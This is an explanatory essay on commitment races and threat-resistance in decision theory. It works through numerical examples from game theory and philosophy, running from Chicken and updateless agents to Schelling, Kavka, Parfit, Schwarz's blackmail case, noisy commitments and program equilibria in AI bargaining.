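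DiGiovanni concluded that two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Let the payoffs be as follows, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| First driver dares | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Let s be a driver's credence that the other will swerve. Daring is then worth

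s × 1 − (1 − s) × 10 = 11s − 10,

and swerving is worth

s × 0 − (1 − s) × 1 = s − 1.

Daring is better exactly when 11s − 10 > s − 1, that is, when s > 0.9.

Suppose each driver thinks there is a 95% chance that the other will swerve. Each expects 0.45 from daring and −0.05 from swerving, so each adopts a policy of daring regardless of what it learns about the other. They crash, and each gets −10. Neither miscalculated, and being updateless did not help. If either driver had responded to learning the other's policy, it would have swerved and lost 1 instead of 10.

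The example requires both drivers to have rather unusual beliefs. If one driver's credence that the other will swerve is 0.95 and the other's is 0.8, the first dares, the second swerves, and nobody crashes. Each of the two drivers at 0.95 must also believe that the other driver is unlike it, since a driver with the same beliefs and reasoning would dare. If they had the same accurate beliefs about each other, they could settle into an equilibrium in which each dares one time in ten, and they would crash only once in a hundred games. DiGiovanni argues that nothing guarantees that they have identical priors.

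The choice of whether to look at the other driver's policy can itself be a game of Chicken. Suppose two drivers who are both willing to look toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, so each gets 0 on average. If only one is willing to look, it sees that the other is set on daring, so it swerves and gets −1, while the other gets +1. If both refuse to look and dare, they crash. These are the payoffs in the table, with "looks" in place of "swerves", so a driver should refuse to look if its credence that the other will look is above 0.9. The choice of whether to look therefore still depends on the driver's prior.

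Yudkowsky replied to Soto that he didn't recognise updatelessness as a refusal to learn or a terror of information. For an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. It should never need to stay ignorant, unless some perverse agent punishes it for learning something even though the punisher loses by doing so.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and admitted that he had caricatured such agents in places for illustration. He said the difficulty is deciding beforehand which information to act on. More responsiveness lets an agent adapt better in some situations but leaves it open to exploitation in others, and no rule strikes the right balance for every prior. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt policies that clash. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent need not regret knowing that the other driver has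 committed to dare. It does not establish what the agent's past self would have wanted it to do with that knowledge, and the past selves of the two drivers at 0.95 would have wanted them to dare anyway.

Soto also questioned whether greater intelligence would remove the problem. As a Go player improves, it beats humans more easily but finds a copy of itself no easier to beat. Smarter agents can get better both at coordinating and at securing a slightly larger share, so anyone who expects them to coordinate easily has to assume that the first ability grows faster. Soto thought it might well turn out that most ways for agents to think about each other are safe, and that practical remedies could greatly shrink the problem, but he had seen no convincing argument that this would happen in most cases.

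### How often threats happen, and whether to give in

None of this shows that such threats will be common. DiGiovanni did not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since they are generally riskier than fair ones, and he thought smart agents would probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He later commented that an agent would probably need quite extreme values by human standards, and little to lose from conflict, to want to make such a commitment. But he thought others were too confident in ruling it out.

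Kokotajlo's view changed more. In 2019 he had said that disastrous commitments were not the default outcome, and in 2020 he added a note calling the problem one of the most important things to think about. In later comments he was more optimistic about the outcome. He now thought an agent who understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a pure consequentialist, and that real agents rarely start out as one. He said humans handle such situations tolerably well, and he expected agents worth calling rational to do better. The incentive to bully is strong for someone sure of meeting only cowards, but it reverses if enough of the others have defences. He still considered the problem a top priority. He worried most about AI systems that defer to human judgement on these questions and about naive consequentialists that people might build, knowingly or not.

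DiGiovanni's argument doesn't show that a target should give in, either. She also has to choose a policy under uncertainty. Suppose again that everyone will threaten her if her policy is to give in, so she loses 4 for certain. If her policy is to refuse, those who check will leave her alone, but a share b of threateners will have committed blind. Her expected loss is then 10b, which is less than 4 exactly when

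b < 0.4.

If one threatener in ten commits blind, refusing costs the target 1 on average and giving in costs her 4. Refusing is clearly the better policy, although she still suffers the worst outcome whenever she meets a threatener who has committed blind. If six in ten commit blind, refusing costs her 6 on average, and she would do better to give in. These figures apply only while she is choosing a policy without knowing which sort of threatener she will meet. Once she knows that a threat is in force, b, the share of threateners who commit blind, no longer matters unless she has a reason to keep reasoning from her prior.

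## The case for deciding by the situation one is in

Many philosophers and game theorists think that a target facing a committed threat has no reason to keep reasoning from her prior. By the time the threat reaches her, her policy has failed to deter it. In the base game she can now lose 4 by giving in or 10 by refusing, so she should give in. People who hold this view also count the later effects of refusing. If other threateners will hear that she refused and leave her alone because of it, that may be worth more than the 6 she would save by giving in. But if refusing brings no further benefit, they think she should give in even if refusing was a good policy before the threat arrived.

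### Why an announced refusal is hard to believe

The economist Reinhard Selten formalized this reasoning in 1965 with the concept of subgame perfection. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point where every player knows what has happened so far. A combination of strategies is subgame perfect if no player could gain by switching alone in any subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. In a short game, one can find such a combination by backward induction, which means working out the best choice at the last move, then at the move before it, and so on back to the start.

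Suppose the target will see the threat and can still choose her answer. If she plans to refuse, the threatener does best to leave her alone, and she then loses nothing by her plan. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, but it isn't subgame perfect. In the subgame that begins with a threat, she would lose 10 by refusing and only 4 by giving in. A threatener who expects her to choose rationally therefore won't believe her if she says she will refuse, so he threatens and she gives in.

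His threat survives the same test only because he can no longer back down. If the target had also bound herself irrevocably before hearing from him, subgame perfection would not rule out her refusal. A mere resolution doesn't achieve this, because she can still abandon it. (Selten himself doubted that people would reason this way through a long series of encounters, which he illustrated with a game about a chain store.)

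This argument assumes that the threatener knows the target's payoffs and believes she is rational, so he can predict what she will do without separate knowledge of her policy. If he can't predict this, it no longer follows that he will make the threat, but her best response to a threat he has already made stays the same.

### Intentions that work only if nobody tests them

Philosophers took up the problem in writing about nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) described a nation whose only reliable way to prevent a nuclear attack is to intend to retaliate. It can't safely bluff, because its rival would probably find out through leaks or espionage. It also knows that if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka concluded that the nation would be right to form the intention and wrong to carry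 it out.

Philosophers had mostly taken for granted that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. Kavka disagreed, arguing that an intention can influence other people whether or not anyone acts on it. A deterrent intention that succeeds prevents the situation in which one would have to act on it. His paradoxes are mainly about morality, but he noted that similar ones arise for self-interest. A small country may deter a larger one from invading if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. A target who resolves to refuse every threat is in the same position as the small country.

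Kavka also doubted that a rational and morally good person could form such an intention just by pledging to act, since she would know that she would have conclusive reasons not to follow through. She might first have to change her own character, for example through re-education that made her vengeful enough to retaliate. Or she could hand the decision to a machine or to someone who was already vengeful.

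All this depends on the rival being able to tell a real intention from a bluff. As Kavka observed, deterrence works only through what the potential wrongdoer believes. If the rival commits himself without finding out what the defender intends, her intention can't influence him, and she gains nothing by forming it. Kavka's reasons against carrying it out would still apply.

In 1984 David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of deterrence, it is also rational to do what the policy requires when deterrence fails, and that nobody can consistently accept the policy while rejecting the act. In a note on his paper, the game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour objected that his calculation was sensible only if a prior commitment guaranteed retaliation.

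The philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can approve of the first and condemn the second without contradiction. He thought it sad that the right act may cause the wrong one. He also considered a point in Gauthier's favour. To form a real intention, you may have to give yourself a desire to carry it out, and carrying it out would then satisfy that desire. Lewis replied that if the new desire clashes with everything else you want, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense. A target who made herself want to defy threateners could still do badly, judged by all her other aims, when she loses 10 instead of 4.

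Lewis's argument for forming the intention to retaliate, like Kavka's, works only if the intention can influence the opponent, but his argument against acting on it applies whatever the opponent knew. He did not think that American nuclear deterrence fit this case, though, because a commander who had just suffered an attack could never be sure that retaliation was useless. The target in the base game has no such doubt, since she knows exactly what she will lose by refusing.

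### Gauthier changes his mind

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew much of his defence of deterrence. He still thought it could be rational to keep a commitment after doing so had become against one's interests. One example was Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. He is very good at reading intentions. By morning you either have the money or you don't, and drinking can only make you ill. Kavka thought it would be irrational to drink. Gauthier thought it rational, because someone who is prepared to drink gains a million dollars and is ill for only a day.

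Gauthier's new test compares keeping a commitment with never having made one. Drinking the toxin passes, because the drinker is still better off than if she had never formed the intention. Carrying out a failed threat doesn't pass, because the threatener is worse off than if he had never made the threat. He made it because he expected to benefit, and he now knows that he was wrong.

A single refusal in the base game fails the same test, because the target loses 10 by refusing and would have lost only 4 if she had never adopted the policy. But Gauthier allowed an agent to judge an act as part of a policy covering many occasions. Suppose that ten people would threaten the target if they thought she gave in, and that she would lose 40 in total by giving in to them all. Her policy of refusing deters nine of them, but the tenth has committed blind. If she refuses him, she loses 10, which is still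 30 less than she would have lost without the policy, so her refusal is rational on Gauthier's account. If five of the ten had committed blind, she would lose 50 by refusing them all. She would then be worse off than without the policy, so it would no longer justify refusing.

He made an exception for what he called apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the person who carried them out. The policy's other gains could not make up for that, so a rational agent could not carry out such a threat, and therefore could not sincerely make one. The same limit applies to refusing to give in. If one of the ten threateners could inflict a loss of 100, a target who had saved 36 by deterring the others would have no reason, on this account, to stand firm against that one.

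Gauthier's later position therefore requires enough other threateners to have known the target's policy, even if this one did not. If no threatener ever learns that she refuses, her policy deters no threats and so has no benefit to offset her loss.

### The man who ignores threats

Derek Parfit had long argued against Gauthier with an example about a person who ignores threats, and he returned to it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). Two men live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. The first always carries out his threats, and he aims to enslave the second by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The second can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

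Parfit agreed that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, but denied that it was rational to ignore this threat and die. Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring it was rational, but later said that one need act on a disposition only while one has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, so acquiring the disposition did make his life better. In this version, a rescue party has just landed, and he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. On Gauthier's revised principle he should still let himself be blown up, which Parfit thought plainly wrong.

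Gauthier could avoid this conclusion by saying that one should act on a disposition only while having it is still beneficial. But he also wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises one could secretly break. When someone could break a promise unnoticed, being trustworthy may no longer benefit her, so the weaker principle would let her break it. By Parfit's argument, Gauthier must therefore either accept that it can be rational to die for a coconut or give up his defence of promise-keeping.

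Parfit also rejected the claim that a good policy makes the acts it leads to rational. The threat-ignorer's disposition protects him, but actually ignoring the fatal threat does not, and is only an unwelcome side effect. Showing that people do better if they believe such acts are rational would not show that they are. Gauthier himself had imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality. Parfit pointed out that if the demon rewarded the belief that only people called Bertie in pink bow ties can act rationally, that belief would still be false.

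The threatener in this story could see the other man's disposition but had forgotten it when he made the fatal threat. This makes the example unusually close to one where the threatener commits blind. If he had never been able to see the disposition, Parfit's case for handing over the coconut would be even stronger, because the disposition would have brought no past benefits either.

In another of Parfit's examples, taken from Schelling, a robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless, and leaves. Parfit thought it rational to take the drug even though the man acts irrationally under its influence. The drug works because the robber sees the man take it and can still change his mind. It would come too late against a threatener who has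 already bound himself, as in the base game.

### Paying a blackmailer one dollar

The dispute revived with functional decision theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory for a philosophy journal. The journal rejected it, though a different paper on the theory, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), did appear in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Schwarz published his objections in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. In its main example, you have a secret that would ruin you, and a blackmailer will keep it if you pay her $1. She predicts people's reactions extremely well, though not infallibly. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else.

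Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay the blackmailer. A follower of functional decision theory refuses, reasoning that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other would accept.

Some defenders answered that a refuser would never receive the threat if the blackmailer predicted perfectly, so he could never lose by refusing it. Schwarz had ruled this out by making the blackmailer fallible. The defenders then pointed out that refusers would still do better on average, because they would rarely be blackmailed. Schwarz agreed that this is often true of purely selfish agents, but he thinks a fairer test is how well people do in the decisions they actually face, however they came to face them. In the discussion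 of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, a defender applied the opposite test and said a trivial calculation shows that winning agents don't give in to blackmail.

Another defender suggested that the person deciding whether to pay can't assume she is real. She may be the hypothetical person whose reaction the blackmailer is predicting, in which case her refusal prevents the real threat. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

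A later commenter on Schwarz's post argued that functional decision theory doesn't always require refusing even a $1 demand. It depends on how often the blackmailer threatens people regardless of what she predicts. Suppose that exposure would cost you $100,000, that she threatens a share b of people unconditionally, and that she otherwise predicts perfectly. A policy of refusing then costs 100,000b dollars on average, and a policy of paying costs $1. Refusing is the better policy only if

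b < 1/100,000.

If the blackmailer threatens even one person in 10,000 regardless of whether they would pay, a policy of refusing costs $10 on average. That is more than the dollar she demands, so a follower of the theory pays. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on how reliably she avoids threatening people who would refuse, but pointed out that if she is reliable enough, a follower of the theory would still accept ruin to save a dollar.

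The two sides disagree most sharply when the threatener almost certainly knew what the target would do. If she would have threatened anyone, this calculation favours paying, and Schwarz would pay too, for reasons that don't depend on what she knew.

Schwarz thinks one can rationally become someone who resists blackmail by caring about something besides the money. A proud person, for example, may prefer ruin to submission. In the base game, a target who values defiance at more than 6 will refuse because she now prefers to, as backward induction predicts. A threatener who knows this leaves her alone. If he doesn't know it and commits anyway, she suffers the full harm, but she still prefers that to giving in.

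### Resolute choice and the foreseen decision

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought people could follow through on such plans without first changing what they want. He contrasted sophisticated choosers with resolute ones. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and adopts only plans she will then be willing to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best overall and later carries it out because she adopted it, even where she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. A resolute target therefore plans to refuse a committed threat and carries out that plan, while a sophisticated target never seriously plans to refuse because she foresees that she would give in.

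If the threatener didn't foresee her resolution, the resolute target still follows her plan and loses 10. McClennen's view can explain why she need not regard herself as irrational, but the plan was good only if she had reason to think that most threateners would foresee her resolution.

In an exchange in *Philosophical Studies*, McClennen attacked the assumption that opponents foresee each other's choices, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard defended it. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, called it the Mutual Predictability Assumption. A player who makes it believes, throughout her reasoning, that her opponent will already expect her to do whatever she finally concludes is rational. McClennen argued that this would lead people to act in a simultaneous game as if they were moving first. In Chicken, each driver would reason that if he drives straight on, the other will have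 foreseen it and swerved. Both would therefore drive straight on and crash.

Gibbard agreed that this would be foolish but denied that it follows. He distinguished two claims. "If I am going to drive straight on, he expects it" can be reasonable for someone who knows that both drivers will work out the rational choice but hasn't yet worked it out herself. But "If I were to drive straight on, he would have expected it" is false if swerving is the rational choice, because the other driver then expects her to swerve and will be wrong about her if she doesn't.

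He gives the example of a prize-winner who must add $58 and $67 correctly to collect her money. She always gets the right answer in the end, so before doing the sum she can correctly think, "If I'm going to answer $130, then the total is $130." But she can't make the total $130 by choosing that answer. Likewise, a target may believe that if refusing is rational, the threatener expects her to refuse. She can't infer that refusing would make it true that he expected it, especially once his threat has arrived.

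The assumption can also fail altogether. Gibbard saw no reason why a correct theory of rationality must single out one choice. If it allows several, a threatener who knows the target's situation, the whole theory and that she is rational may still not know whether she will refuse. Her policy then can't deter him merely because it is rational.

### Binding oneself beforehand

Someone who would give in to a committed threat can still act in advance to make herself unable to give in. Schwarz discusses this kind of binding in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. In that problem, a very good predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects you to take that box alone and leave a second box, which visibly contains $1,000. Once the boxes are in front of you, taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed one contains, so Schwarz would take both. But he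 thinks that if you know about the game before the prediction is made, and can bind yourself to take only the closed box, you should. By binding he means turning your later self into an automaton that carries out the plan, so your later self makes no decision that could be irrational.

A target could do the same by putting her money out of her own reach before anyone threatens her, provided threateners find out in time. An updateless target does not need to do this, because she acts as if she had bound herself in advance for every situation, including those she did not foresee.

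Schwarz doubts that such general binding is wise. He imagines a second predictor, who fills the closed box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes this time, but those who had committed to taking one box in the original problem leave with $1,000 and the others with $1,001,000. He argues that you can't tell which commitment to make without knowing which predictor you are more likely to meet. For a target, the second predictor would be someone who seeks out people who refuse threats and harms them for it. A commenter objected that people reward trustworthiness all the time, whereas predictors of the second kind are rare. Schwarz answered that ordinary people also care about integrity, reputation and punishing unfairness, so the everyday cases may not need a new decision theory.

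Binding and updatelessness also differ in how they treat threateners who have already committed. Suppose a target learns on Wednesday that ten people have considered threatening her. Five of them forecast on Tuesday that she would give in, and committed. The other five will look at her arrangements on Thursday before deciding. If she does nothing, she gives in to all ten and loses 40. If she binds herself to refuse everyone, she deters the Thursday five but loses 50 to the Tuesday five, whose commitments she can no longer affect. She does best by binding herself to refuse only those who commit after Wednesday, so that she gives in to the Tuesday five and loses 20.

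An updateless target in her place would refuse all ten, because that policy looked best before Tuesday. If the Tuesday forecasters were good at predicting her in particular, they would have foreseen this and left her alone, and she would lose nothing. If they had assumed she was like most people, they would have committed anyway, and she would lose 50.

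## Whether the threatener's choice responds to the target's policy

Samin and DiGiovanni disagree about how well refusal protects a target largely because they expect different proportions of threateners to read her policy correctly.

Let s be the chance that a threatener's choice tracks the target's policy, meaning that he threatens her if she would give in and leaves her alone if she would refuse. Let t be the chance that a threatener whose choice doesn't track her policy threatens her.

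### How closely he has to track her

In the base game, the target loses 4 if she gives in to a threat and 10 if she refuses one. If her policy is to give in, all the threateners who track it will threaten her, and so will a share t of the rest. Her expected loss is

4s + 4(1 − s)t.

If her policy is to refuse, she faces threats only from those who don't track it, and her expected loss is

10(1 − s)t.

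Refusing is therefore better ex ante when

4s > 6(1 − s)t.

The left side is the loss she avoids by deterring threateners who respond to her policy, and the right side is the extra harm she suffers from those who don't.

| Chance that a threatener who doesn't track her policy threatens anyway (t) | Refusing is better if s is above |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3/23, or 13% |
| 1/4 | 3/11, or 27% |
| 1/2 | 3/7, or 43% |
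| 1 | 3/5, or 60% |

More generally, if giving in costs her L and a carried-out threat costs her H, refusing is better when

s > t(H − L) / (L + t(H − L)).

With t = 1, this simplifies to s > 1 − L/H. The threatener must therefore track her more closely when the harm is large compared with the demand, as in Schwarz's $1 blackmail case.

In the base game, the threatener can be much less accurate. Suppose he misreads the target's policy with probability ε, whichever policy she has, and always acts on what he thinks he sees. On average, she then loses 10ε by refusing and 4(1 − ε) by giving in, so refusing is better as long as ε is below 2/7, which means he reads her policy correctly more than about 71% of the time.

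Samin's advice assumes that s is close to 1 for any threatener clever enough to worry about. DiGiovanni thinks s could be low even among very capable agents, because they may deliberately keep their choices from depending on the target's. Schwarz and Parfit think neither s nor t matters once a threat has arrived, unless refusing would affect later threats.

Decision theorists also disagree about which threateners to count in s. Suppose a target must choose one policy for ten potential threateners. Four will look at her policy before deciding, three have already predicted it correctly and acted on their prediction, and three have committed without seeing or predicting it. If she is an evidential or functional decision theorist, she counts the predictors along with the four who look, so s is 0.7. She would lose 30 by refusing and 40 by giving in, so she refuses. If she is a causal decision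 theorist, she takes the predictors' actions as given and gives in whether or not they have threatened her. If they have not, she would lose 30 by refusing and 28 by giving in. If they have, she would lose 60 by refusing and 40 by giving in.

### A slightly blurred view of a commitment

A threatener who can see the target's policy may still have reason to disregard it. Models of commitment usually assume that one party moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these assumptions and found that even slight noise in what the second mover sees eliminates the advantage of moving first.

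In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) used a small game similar to Bagwell's example. A leader chooses S or C, and then a follower chooses S or C. The table gives their payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader's move. If she can see his move, he plays S, she matches it, and he gets 4.80. If she can't, he plays C, because C gives him more whatever she does. She expects this and plays C too, so he gets only 3.20.

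Now suppose her signal of his move is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain that he plays S, she will dismiss a C signal as an error and play S anyway. But then he can switch to C without changing her choice and get 6.40, so she was wrong to be certain. Both players choose C in the only pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which each player picks a single option for sure. The leader gets 3.20, the same as if she had seen nothing.

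Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower always plays S after an S signal, and plays S 49% of the time after a C signal. She has reason to heed the signal because the leader sometimes plays C. His payoff averages about 4.78, so he keeps almost all the benefit of moving first. Even with 10% noise, it averages 4.60.

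Huck and Müller had economics undergraduates play the game for money, with a new partner each round. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 did so in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a longer session with 11 pairs and 10% noise, 9 leaders played S in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly treated the signal as accurate, playing C after only 16 of 212 S signals across all the noisy sessions, and leaders learned to rely on this.

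A small cost of observing the leader's move can have the same effect as noise. A follower who is already certain of the move won't pay to check it, so she won't notice if the leader changes it. John Morgan and Felix Várdy showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, such a cost leaves the players with the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower could see nothing. They also found that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) let the second mover choose how precise a signal to buy and found a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

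### Refusal under noise

Unlike the leader's commitment to S, a policy of refusal can lower the target's payoff only if someone tests it. The leader who plays S gives up 1.60 that he could have had by secretly playing C. A target whom nobody threatens gets 0 whatever her policy, so she has no reason to abandon refusal secretly. The equilibrium in which she refuses and nobody threatens her therefore survives, however poorly threateners can see her policy.

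The equilibrium in which the threatener threatens and the target gives in also survives when he observes her policy with slight noise. If he could see her policy perfectly, she could rule this equilibrium out by committing to refuse. With slight noise, a threatener who is certain that she gives in will dismiss any sign of refusal as an error and threaten her anyway.

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in almost all games, at least one of the outcomes predicted under perfect observation remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when observation is slightly noisy. But the result excludes games with coincidences in the payoffs, such as this one, where the target gets zero under either policy.

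That coincidence disappears if some threats come regardless of her policy. Suppose that 5% of threateners threaten her whatever they see, and the others leave her alone because they are certain that she refuses. She then loses 0.5 on average by refusing and would lose only 0.2 by giving in. She can switch without attracting more threats, because the others would dismiss any sign of the change as an error. But their certainty would then be mistaken, so her refusing while they leave her alone is no longer an equilibrium. In the only pure equilibrium left, everyone threatens her and she gives in, losing 4.

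She can still do much better in a mixed equilibrium of the kind van Damme and Hurkens described. Suppose the ordinary threateners misread her policy one time in twenty. They leave her alone if she seems to be a refuser, and threaten her with probability m if she seems to give in. Refusing then costs her

10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × m),

and giving in costs her

4 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 × m).

The two policies give her the same loss, about 0.55, when m is about 0.1. An ordinary threatener is willing to randomise only if a target who seems to give in really does so one time in three, his break-even point. This holds if she gives in about 2.6% of the time and refuses otherwise. Deterrence survives here because threateners find apparent weakness credible enough to act on it sometimes.

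The theory doesn't guarantee that the parties will end up in this better equilibrium. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that standard criteria for choosing among equilibria favour pure ones in which any deviation leaves the player worse off. In a mixed equilibrium, a player who randomises is indifferent between the options. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the mixed equilibrium, but Adolph and Wolfstetter called it unusual for doing so.

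Adolph and Wolfstetter studied a version of Selten's chain-store game. A monopolist faces a series of firms that might enter its markets, and there is a small chance that it can bind itself to fight them. The firms see its announced plan with slight errors, and the plan can't include random choices. In the only equilibrium outcome, every firm enters and the monopolist never fights. A monopolist unable to bind itself would copy any plan that included fighting, so the announcement wouldn't help entrants tell whether the monopolist was bound. A target who has bound herself to refuse has the same problem if everyone else also claims to refuse.

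### Making a policy known and being hard to reach

In practice, parties have to make their commitments convincing. Schelling gave the example of a government whose negotiators are bound by legislation. If the legislature clearly won't meet in time to change the law, the other side can see that the negotiators can't concede. The review *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes his observation that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. A threatener who knows of the penalty can work out that she will refuse to pay, and doesn't have to take her word for it.

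A refusal policy is hard to observe before anyone has made a threat. Conitzer (2016) notes in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that attackers in security models can usually watch the defender repeatedly and learn how often she takes each action, and asks what happens if the attacker can observe only some aspects of her behaviour. A burglar can watch a guard's rounds for a month, but a threatener cannot watch a target refuse until somebody has threatened her. Until then, the threatener can see only indirect evidence of what she would do, such as a law or a public statement.

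A target can also protect herself by making herself unable to receive threats. Schelling described trade negotiators who may discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars. If their instructions don't let them take notice of other goods, a rival can't use the talks to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. The LessWrong review also quotes his remark that firms hire collection agencies partly so that they won't be available to hear debtors' pleas or threats.

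In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling recalled British and American diplomats trying to warn Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, what would happen to his country if he stayed obstinate. They apparently couldn't tell whether he understood. Schelling thought a threat can't work on someone who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself, and wrote that in such a case "you very likely will not even make it."

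A target who cannot be reached does not have to persuade anyone that she would refuse against her own interests, because she cannot give in. But the threatener must still know, before he commits, that she cannot be reached.

### Programs that read each other

Parties could see each other's policies most clearly if each handed its decision to a program that could read the other program's code. Game theorists call an equilibrium in the choice of such programs a program equilibrium. DiGiovanni gives a classic example, McAfee's program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate. A player who submits anything else will face defection, so neither gains by switching.

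DiGiovanni stresses that this needs no unusual decision theory. A causal decision theorist would submit the same program, because the other program will read it and respond. In McAfee's version, two programs that differ by a single character will defect against each other. Later versions avoid this by cooperating if they can prove that the other program will cooperate, or by using a recursive method. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) that this work had neglected cases where the players have private information, and they propose a framework for those cases.

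In the base game, programs that read each other can produce either no threat or a successful one. Suppose the target's program refuses all threats and the threatener's program threatens only targets whose programs give in. The threatener makes no threat, and neither party can do better by changing only its own program. Now suppose the threatener's program always threatens, and the target's program gives in to programs that always threaten but refuses all others. The threatener gets 4, the target loses 4, and again neither can do better by switching. In both cases each program reads the other perfectly, but the parties had to choose their programs before either program read the other.

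### Why a threatener may choose not to look

A party could avoid a clash by reading its counterpart's program before choosing its own, but it may face a higher demand as a result. DiGiovanni gives an example in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, a 2026 essay on bargaining between AI systems. Alice has registered her program on a trusted server, where Bob can read it before committing to his own. Reading it would let him make a demand compatible with hers. But her program may be able to check whether he accessed the server. If he did, he probably wanted to adapt to her demands, which suggests that he will concede. She therefore has a reason to add a clause that demands more from anyone who looked first. If she can't write such a clause, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he has looked.

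Suppose they are dividing $10, and Bob expects to be left with $3 if he looks. If he commits blind to demanding $5, he gets it with probability q, and otherwise they fight. If fighting leaves him with nothing, he does better not to look when

5q > 3,

that is, when q is above 60%. If fighting would cost him $10, q has to be above 87%. DiGiovanni doesn't claim that Bob must take the risk, only that he might, depending on his values, his beliefs and his tolerance for risk.

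Bob could instead commit blind to a program that lowers its demands if they clash with Alice's. DiGiovanni argues that this runs into the same problem. Alice has a reason to demand more from any program that adjusts like this, so Bob may prefer one that doesn't.

Both arguments assume that Alice expects Bob to concede if he looks or adjusts. If she knew that he would look but still insist on half, her extra demand would only cause a fight. Bob's policy would then be close to what Yudkowsky recommends, but he would have to convince Alice that he would follow it before she chose her program.

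In the base game, a threatener can also do worse by looking at the target's policy before committing. Suppose a target can tell whether he looked. She can deter threateners who look by refusing them, but she can't deter those who commit blind, so she is tempted to give in to them. A threatener who looks gets 0 whether the target refuses only those who look or refuses everyone. If he commits blind, he gets 4 against the first kind of target and loses 2 against the second. Suppose that of a hundred targets, 30 refuse everyone, 20 refuse only those who look, and 50 always give in. Compared with looking, committing blind to threatening all hundred gains him 80 from the 20 and loses him 60 against the 30, so he does better by 20 if he doesn't look.

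Targets who make an exception for blind threateners therefore help lower s for everyone. If enough targets followed Yudkowsky's advice to answer a threat the same way regardless of who committed first, threateners would no longer gain by not looking at the target's policy. But a single target who follows it loses 6 more each time a blind threatener threatens her anyway, and much of the benefit goes to others unless threateners can learn about her in particular.

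DiGiovanni thinks that, in game theory generally, it is better to ask what the parties are likely to believe about each other than to assume they are in equilibrium. An equilibrium normally requires the parties to predict each other well, but a party may prefer to stay uncertain if learning enough to make such predictions can leave it with a worse deal. His objection applies to both Bagwell's result and van Damme and Hurkens's reply, since both are about what happens in equilibrium.

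### The delay before anyone can check

Even a threatener willing to look at the target's policy may have to decide before it has reliable evidence of that policy. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a party that commits makes its commitment verifiable and tries to communicate it, possibly with some delay, as in Schelling's example of bargaining by post.

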